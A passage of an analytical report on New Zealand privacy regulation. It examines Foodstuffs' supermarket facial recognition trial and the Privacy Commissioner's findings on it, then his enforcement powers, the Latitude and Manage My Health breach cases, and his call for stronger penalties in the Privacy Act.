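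This is the best available estimate of the share of alerts that were wrong, but it isn't exact, because staff may have rejected some correct matches and confirmed some false ones. Only about one in 420,000 scans produced a false alert, but nearly one in three alerts was wrong. The Office describes the threshold, which Foodstuffs raised from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, as the likelihood that two images match. If that were literally true, no more than a tenth of alerts should have been wrong, so staff would do better to treat the score as a measure of similarity.

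Checking stopped most, but not all, of the false alerts from leading to a confrontation. Scoop's *Facial Recognition Trial Shows Promise In Fighting Retail Crime* (2024) reports early results that Retail NZ, a trade association, gave in September 2024. They included one reported misidentification and four other cases in which staff established a customer's identity by talking to them. Staff approached someone after about half of all alerts, so even if all five cases were mistakes, only about 0.6% of approaches were to the wrong person.

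The true number may be higher. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, Sagen reviewed the full inquiry report and estimated up to 13 failures of the checking process, including approaches that two employees had not verified. Sagen added another 104 cases, in which the stores' notes were too unclear to tell what had happened, to reach 117 "potential" failures. An unclear note is not evidence of a mistake, so 117 is an upper limit, but poor record-keeping left Webster unable to establish the real figure.

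### The effect on serious harm

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour in the stores by 16%. RNZ (2024) reported that this meant preventing about 100 assaults, incidents of abuse and similar events. A director of the firm attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching people the system had flagged.

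The estimate is less certain than a single percentage suggests. Scarlatti had planned to compare the 25 stores with others that had no facial recognition, but according to Sagen those stores reported less and less as the trial went on. The evaluator instead compared outcomes over time, without random assignment, which makes it harder to separate the technology's effect from other changes. The reported number of events prevented has also changed. Retail NZ's early results put it at 130, as Scoop reported, and Foodstuffs now says about 115. Either figure works out at four or five events per store over seven months, or one for roughly every two million scans.

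The loss of the comparison stores made the question Webster had set himself harder to answer. There is reasonable evidence that facial recognition reduced harm, but much weaker evidence that it did so better than measures such as extra security guards would have.

### What Webster found lawful

On 4 June 2025 Webster found that the "live facial recognition technology model" used in the trial complied with the Privacy Act. Scanning everyone was highly intrusive, in his view, but the safeguards had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the main ones. Besides rapid deletion, two-person checks and the higher threshold, they were:

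- a watchlist only of people who had engaged in seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence;
- no one under 18, and no one whom staff thought vulnerable, on the watchlist;
- no sharing of watchlists between stores;
- access for trained, authorised staff only;
- no use of the images to train software;
- reviews and improvements after errors.

His finding applied only to this system as Foodstuffs ran it. Russell McVeagh's *OPC report released on facial recognition technology* quotes the inquiry report's statement that it was "not a green light for more general use of FRT". Other businesses would have to show their own need for the technology and address nine areas he set out. He also did not approve permanent use or expansion by Foodstuffs as things stood. The company first had to bring its written procedures and system settings into line with what stores actually did, and keep reviewing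 whether the technology was still justified. He expected it to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and staff responses.

Lawyers read the decision as more encouraging than its wording suggested. Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future* accepts that the findings are not a green light, "but they open the door". That seems right, because retailers now had a list of measures that the regulator had accepted in a real shop, which is much more useful than a general principle.

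### Staff safety and the objections

Retailers' main argument for facial recognition is staff safety. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) counts 7,257 harmful events in its stores in 2025, up 5.9% in a year, including assaults, threats and robberies. Between 2023 and 2025, repeat offenders committed 58% of the recorded crime in the stores that use facial recognition. Guards had tried to recognise them from memory, which fails when a different guard is on duty or the offender changes appearance. The company had tried more security and training, better store layouts and, in smaller stores, fog cannons, but none of these identified known offenders at the door.

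Sagen objects that this puts everyone under surveillance because of a few people, in shops that many cannot avoid. A small town may have no other supermarket, so shoppers who see a sign at the entrance have little choice. Only 67% of customers surveyed during the trial knew that their store was using facial recognition. Webster shared some of this concern, calling the risks "particularly critical" where people need an essential service. He answered that deleting non-matching images at once left "very little privacy impact" on most shoppers. Deletion does not address an objection to the scan itself, but the Act generally requires notice of collection, not consent.

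Sagen goes further and calls continued use unlawful because Foodstuffs did not prove that the technology was accurate or necessary. This legal conclusion is weaker than the criticism of the evidence, because a company can take the reasonable steps that IPP 8 requires and still make mistakes. Sagen also questions how independently the Office could judge a trial that it had proposed and helped to shape. There is no sign that the Office's involvement changed the outcome, but it was a reason to publish the evidence in detail.

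Bias is the hardest objection to answer. After the trial, Consumer NZ complained in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* that the company had gathered no evidence on whether its use of the technology was racially discriminatory, yet was still using it in all 25 stores. Webster conceded much of this, saying that developers had built the software overseas without training it on New Zealand's population, so "we can't be completely confident" that it had dealt with bias, including against Māori and Pacific people. He therefore insisted that people check every alert before acting on it.

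Human checks reduce the harm but do not remove the bias. If the software produces more false alerts about Māori shoppers, staff will examine Māori faces more often even when they reject every false match. The errors in the trial also happened despite a rule requiring two people to check.

### Since the code took effect

Foodstuffs South Island, a separate company, was trialling facial recognition in three Christchurch supermarkets by December 2025. RNZ (2025) reported that the company kept all minors off its watchlist, in line with one of Webster's safeguards, even though its own assessment found that six of its ten worst offenders were under 18.

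Foodstuffs North Island published its new assessment in August 2026, the month the code began to apply to its existing system, and decided to continue using the system. It has raised the threshold again, to 93%, and consulted two outside Māori data specialists. It also offers a process based on tikanga to people whom staff misidentify. Offenders stay on a store's watchlist for up to two years and accomplices for three months. The watchlist criteria cover verbal abuse, property damage and theft of high-value items as well as violence.

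Foodstuffs claims a public benefit from safer stores and a private benefit from losing less stock. The safety claim helps it under rule 1, because the safety benefit need only outweigh the privacy risk. But Foodstuffs weighed the two itself, as the code allows. During the consultation, advocacy groups and some government submitters had warned that organisations might not judge their own systems objectively. The Act provides no large fines to discourage a generous self-assessment.

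The evaluator now estimates that between February 2024 and early July 2026 the technology prevented 369 serious incidents and reduced serious harmful behaviour by 13%. Because that period includes the trial, when the estimated reduction was 16%, the effect has probably been smaller since the trial ended. This is consistent with Sagen's warning that deterrence fades, though a change in method or in the stores could also explain the difference. Foodstuffs cites tests by the US standards agency NIST as evidence that the software is accurate on unposed images, and describes staff training and quarterly reviews of the watchlist. The assessment includes no results on accuracy by skin tone or ethnicity, although Webster had said 14 months earlier that he expected the company to monitor the effect of skin tone.

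## Enforcement, advice on legislation and the call for a stronger Privacy Act

Foodstuffs assessed its own facial recognition system, and most agencies likewise judge their own handling of personal information. When an agency seriously mishandles it, Webster can investigate, question people under oath, order improvements and criticise the agency publicly, but he cannot fine it. Two very large data breaches during his term have tested how much he can do without that power, and he has increasingly asked for a stronger Privacy Act.

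### Powers and penalties

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner tries persuasion first. Its *Compliance and Regulatory Action Framework* (2020), which predates Webster's appointment, arranges the Office's tools in a pyramid, with education and advice at the bottom, investigations and public statements in the middle, and binding orders and prosecution at the top. In a serious case, staff can go straight to orders or prosecution. They consider how much harm the agency caused, how many people it affected, whether action would deter others and whether the agency cooperated.

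Much of the work starts with a complaint. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner received 1,598 complaints in the year to June 2025, according to its *Annual report of the Privacy Commissioner 2025* (2025). That is more than twice the number it closed five years earlier. The most common complaint is that an agency will not give someone their own information. In those cases the Commissioner can issue an access direction, a binding order to hand it over. Across all types of complaint, the Office negotiated a payment for 6.5% of the complainants whose cases it accepted.

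Agencies must also notify the Commissioner and the people affected as soon as practicable if they have a breach that has caused serious harm or is likely to. Rijo points out that the Act sets no fixed deadline, and that the 72 hours many accounts give is the Office's expectation. The Office received 1,093 notifications in 2024/25.

A compliance notice is a written order for an agency to fix a breach of the Act, sometimes by a set date. The agency can appeal to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. If it neither appeals nor complies, the Commissioner has to ask the Tribunal for an order, and the agency commits an offence only if it disobeys that order. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Our privacy toolkit* lists the offences, and Rijo cites the insurer Vero for the ceiling on damages. Amounts are in New Zealand dollars.

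| What happened | Maximum penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An agency breaches a principle or code and harms someone | Damages of $350,000 a person | Human Rights Review Tribunal |
| An agency fails to report a serious breach | Fine of $10,000 | A court, on conviction |
| An agency disobeys a Tribunal order enforcing a compliance notice | Fine of $10,000 | A court, on conviction |
| Someone obstructs or misleads the Commissioner, or ignores a lawful demand | Fine of $10,000 | A court, on conviction |
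| Someone impersonates another person to get at their information, or destroys information that a person has asked to see | Fine of $10,000 | A court, on conviction |

Most of these fines punish silence, obstruction or disobedience. There is no fine for losing people's information through poor security, however many people are harmed. The Office also rarely goes to court. In January 2026 its deputy head, Liz MacPherson, confirmed that it had prosecuted nobody since 1 June 2024. It had also referred no cases since mid-2024 to the Director of Human Rights Proceedings, an official who can take privacy cases to the Tribunal.

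### The organisation that stopped answering

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *PBN/3886 [2026] NZPrivCmr3* (2026), a case note published in October 2026, describes an organisation that operated in New Zealand but had an overseas parent company. After the organisation reported a privacy breach, the Office's compliance team read its privacy policies as part of the routine follow-up. The policies followed overseas law and did not mention the New Zealand Privacy Act. The organisation also had not clearly identified itself as the body collecting people's information, which IPP 3 requires. Staff raised these concerns and asked for information, but the organisation stopped replying.

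The Commissioner can make an "adverse comment" about an agency, usually in public, after giving it a chance to respond. In this case, the Office offered the organisation that chance and again got no answer. It then sent its criticism only to the parent company and a body that accredits the organisation.

The Office judged this more likely to work than public criticism, and it may have been right. A parent company can give orders, and few organisations can safely ignore their accreditor. But the tactic depends on other people's authority, and many small businesses have neither a parent company nor an accreditor. The Office could also have used its legal power to demand the information, but nothing in its account suggests that it did. It published no outcome, so it is unclear whether the organisation changed its policies, and the organisation's customers do not know that the note is about them.

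The Office did name Ultimate Care, an aged-care company that had failed to report a breach. According to Simpson Grierson's *Privacy Commissioner takes stand*, the Office did not pursue a fine, because the company had engaged productively, trained its staff and improved its procedures, but named it as a lesson to others. The organisation in PBN/3886, which went silent, was not named. There is some logic to this, since failing to notify is an offence and that organisation only "may not have been" complying, but naming only the company that cooperated does little to encourage others to cooperate.

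### Latitude and Manage My Health

In May 2023 Webster opened an investigation into what he called New Zealand's biggest data breach, at Latitude Financial Services, a lender that operates in the country through Gem Finance and Gem Visa. Latitude had told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner about the breach on 16 March, according to the Office's *New Zealand Australia investigation into Latitude breach begins*. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) joined him in the two countries' first joint privacy investigation. Each regulator could still reach its own decision, according to the OAIC's *Joint Australia-New Zealand investigation into Latitude group* (2023).

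Webster does not appear to have published a finding on Latitude. In a letter of 2 December 2025, MacPherson told a member of the public that the investigation was still going on (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2025). She refused the person's request, which was only for metadata about the Office's correspondence with Latitude and the Australians, citing the Act's duty of secrecy. Webster had promised in 2023 to use his powers "promptly". Secrecy may be necessary during an investigation, but after more than two and a half years it had left Latitude's customers with no finding about who was at fault.

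He dealt much faster with Manage My Health, a website where patients can see their medical records. According to *Manage My Health and Health NZ breached Privacy Act* (McBeth, 2026), a hacker used compromised credentials to exploit a vulnerability in the site on 21 December 2025. The hacker stole the health information of about 99,000 people and put it up for sale. Around 91% of them lived in Northland, because it was the only region where the public health service, Health NZ, had an arrangement to send hospital discharge information through the site.

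Webster's first report, on 27 May 2026, found that Manage My Health and Health NZ had both breached the security rule in the health privacy code. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner finds Manage My Health and Health NZ breached Privacy Act* describes several failures that together caused the data breach. Manage My Health had gaps in its security and no system to detect someone taking large amounts of data. Health NZ had put no privacy or security specialists on the project team, relied too much on the company's own assurances and signed a generic contract. Family doctors, who also use the portal, could not have prevented the theft.

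He found further breaches in his final report on 30 October. News Wire's *Manage My Health breached privacy rules, final report finds* (2026) reported that Manage My Health had imported hospital records for Northland patients who had no account, and had waited two years before asking inactive users whether they wanted to keep their accounts. The Office generally expects an agency to ask after 12 months. Webster also told agencies to plan for breaches in advance, because it is more stressful to "create your crisis management playbook as you respond to the crisis", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Final report into Manage My Health inquiry a wake-up call for agencies* (2026).

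The main sanction was a pair of compliance notices. In May, Webster announced that he intended to issue them and called them the strongest tool he had. He issued them on 23 September, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Manage My Health Inquiry* (2026). Both organisations had already improved their security by May, so the notices mostly required them to finish the improvements and prove that they worked. This helps future patients but does not remedy the harm already done. However, people whose records the hacker stole can complain to the Office, and if enough of them went on to win damages at the Tribunal, those damages could cost the two organisations far more than any fine in the Act.

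Webster has issued compliance notices to other public bodies, including an earlier one to Oranga Tamariki, the ministry for children, after a series of privacy breaches seriously harmed children and families. He found that the ministry still lacked systems strong enough to prevent more breaches, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Oranga Tamariki slapped with compliance notice for Privacy Act breaches*.

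In July 2026 Webster told RNZ that staff snooping, when employees look up personal information without authorisation, made up 25% of reported breaches, and that he thought the true share was much higher. His examples, reported in Human Resources Director's *Privacy Commissioner flags lack of systems to stop 'creepy' employee snooping* (2026), were a delivery worker who used a customer's address to ask whether she was single and a health professional who sent inappropriate messages to a young patient after opening her records. Webster called such behaviour creepy and a form of harassment. He also warned that criminals bribe or threaten staff for access, and that banks and insurers are particularly at risk. Most of his advice was for employers, who he said should train staff and have systems to stop snooping.

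### Advice on new laws

As an adviser, Webster can address problems before they need investigating. The main change to the Act during his term is IPP 3A, which requires an agency to tell people when it gets information about them from another source. The agency need only take reasonable steps to do so, and there are exceptions. Rijo traces the change to the European Union, which had identified the gap when assessing whether New Zealand's law was equivalent to its own. A bill introduced in September 2023 drew 55 submissions and became law two years later.

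Before the rule took effect, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) justified it by explaining that people cannot ask to see or correct information if they do not know who holds it. The Office then wrote detailed guidance and ran webinars for particular sectors. But the rule does not require agencies to tell people about information collected before May 2026.

Webster also reports to the European Commission every six months. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *22nd Supplementary Report to EC* (2026), he confirmed that the level of data protection had not fallen in the second half of 2025. During those months he was also telling New Zealanders that the Act needed major changes. Both can be true, because a law can be stable and still too weak, but a government reluctant to change the Act could easily cite the report in its defence.

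Webster took no clear side on the proposal to ban under-16s from social media. In *Privacy Commissioner statement on under-16s social media ban*, issued by his office on 25 August 2026, he agreed that online harm is "real and serious". But to keep children out, platforms would also have to check adults' ages, and he warned of data breaches, inaccurate age estimates and companies reusing old information to guess people's ages. He wanted public consultation and a look at how similar limits had worked overseas.

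His Office had already influenced the bill. Platforms may hire other companies to check ages, and those companies would then handle the sensitive information. Webster had asked how the bill's privacy protections would apply to them, and was pleased that officials had addressed this, though he did not explain how they had done so. He had raised a related problem after the Manage My Health breach, when he recommended changing the Privacy Act to make outside providers liable for poor security even when they hold information on another agency's behalf. The age-limit bill may not pass. Burt (2026) reports in *NZ ruling, opposition party support may not be enough for social media* that both major parties support age limits, but that there is opposition within the governing coalition.

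He was more openly critical of the Policing Amendment Bill earlier in 2026. According to releases listed by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, he warned that the bill's intelligence-gathering powers would create significant risks for New Zealanders' privacy and rights.

A public inquiry into the disappearance of the Phillips children, whose father hid them for nearly four years, found that government departments had failed to share vital information. Officials often cite privacy as the reason for not sharing. In September 2026 Webster responded in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Act does not stand in the way of protecting children* (2026) that there is "no legislative barrier" to sharing information when a child's safety or wellbeing is at risk. He promised professionals in the field that they would not get into trouble for sharing information to protect a child, unless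 they did it in bad faith.

This plain assurance from the regulator should help a nervous social worker more than rereading the principles would. But staff at Oranga Tamariki had also seen Webster order their ministry to stop information getting into the wrong hands. The law is consistent, because telling someone who can protect a child is different from leaking the child's file. Even so, a worker in a hurry may find it safer to say nothing.

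### The case for a stronger Act

Webster set out his reform programme on 1 December 2025, the Privacy Act's fifth anniversary. He argued that the Act gives many organisations too little incentive to meet "even the most basic privacy requirements", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Act 2020 turns 5 changes are needed* (2025). He asked for five changes, including civil penalties, a right to have information erased and tougher safeguards for automated decisions about people, as MLex's *New Zealand privacy chief calls for stronger fines, controls on automated decision-making* (2025) reported.

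Webster repeated the case for a stronger Privacy Act on 25 November 2026, after a run of breaches and cyber attacks. He said that, in his Office's experience, compliance "remains too low", and that AI was "really upping the stakes" because organisations now hold more data in connected systems and attackers use AI too. He said the Act therefore needed "the right tools to motivate compliance", LiveNews.co.nz reported. He added that Privacy Commissioners had been raising the lack of incentives for a decade, and that many other countries have significant financial penalties.

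It is difficult to check how low compliance is. Complaints rose by about a fifth in 2024/25 and notifications of serious breaches by more than 40%, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner insists New Zealand's laws need modernising* (2025). Those increases could reflect worse practice, more attacks or more people knowing their rights. Webster mainly sees agencies that somebody complains about or that report themselves, and he wants the power to audit others.

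His November statement also cited public support of 73% for large court-ordered fines for serious breaches, 70% for audits and 67% for small infringement fines. Those figures are for Māori respondents and understate overall support, which was 75%, 74% and 72% respectively, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Research on Privacy Concerns and Use of Personal Information* (2026). AK Research surveyed 1,245 adults online from 12 March to 1 April 2026, combining a nationally representative sample of 1,000 with 245 additional Māori respondents, which brought the number of Māori to 428. Support for each power was two or three points lower than in 2025, roughly the margin of error.

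One survey question was whether the Commissioner "should have the following powers". The first was to ask a court for a large fine when an agency had caused a serious breach "either intentionally or due to negligence". This is easy to agree with, because the wording makes the agency at fault and includes no amount. The answers are good evidence that people want careless organisations to face consequences, but weaker evidence of support for any particular system of fines. Only 18% of respondents were very or extremely confident that the law adequately protects their information.

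When the Act was new, John Edwards defended its modest penalties. Rijo reports him saying that the Act was meant to be in the middle of the international range, and that New Zealand should try compliance notices before considering fines on a European scale. New Zealand has now had the notices for six years. In the Manage My Health case, a notice came nine months after the theft and required work that was already under way. This supports Webster's view that notices alone give companies little reason to invest in security beforehand. Parliament's 2025 amendment gave agencies a new duty but left the maximum fine at $10,000.

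However, fines might not have been the best remedy in that case, because Health NZ is publicly funded and fining it would largely move public money around. An audit of the portal before the attack might have found the security gaps that Health NZ missed by trusting the company's assurances.

Audits need staff, and the Office is small. Its total income in 2024/25 was $7.835 million, including $7.64 million from the Crown, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025 finance and performance* (2025). Indian Weekender's *NZ Told to Toughen Privacy Laws as Breaches Rise* reported that government funding had fallen from $8.1 million and that inflation had reduced its value further.

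The Public Service Association, a union, argued in January 2026 that this cut made the government partly to blame for the Manage My Health breach. Its statement on Scoop, *Govt. Must Accept Blame For ManageMyHealth Breach As It Ignored Funding Crisis*, overstates the link, because a better-funded Office would still have had no power to audit the portal. But it quotes a notice on the Office's website warning that high demand may cause delays. Without more money, any new auditors would probably have to come from the staff who handle complaints.
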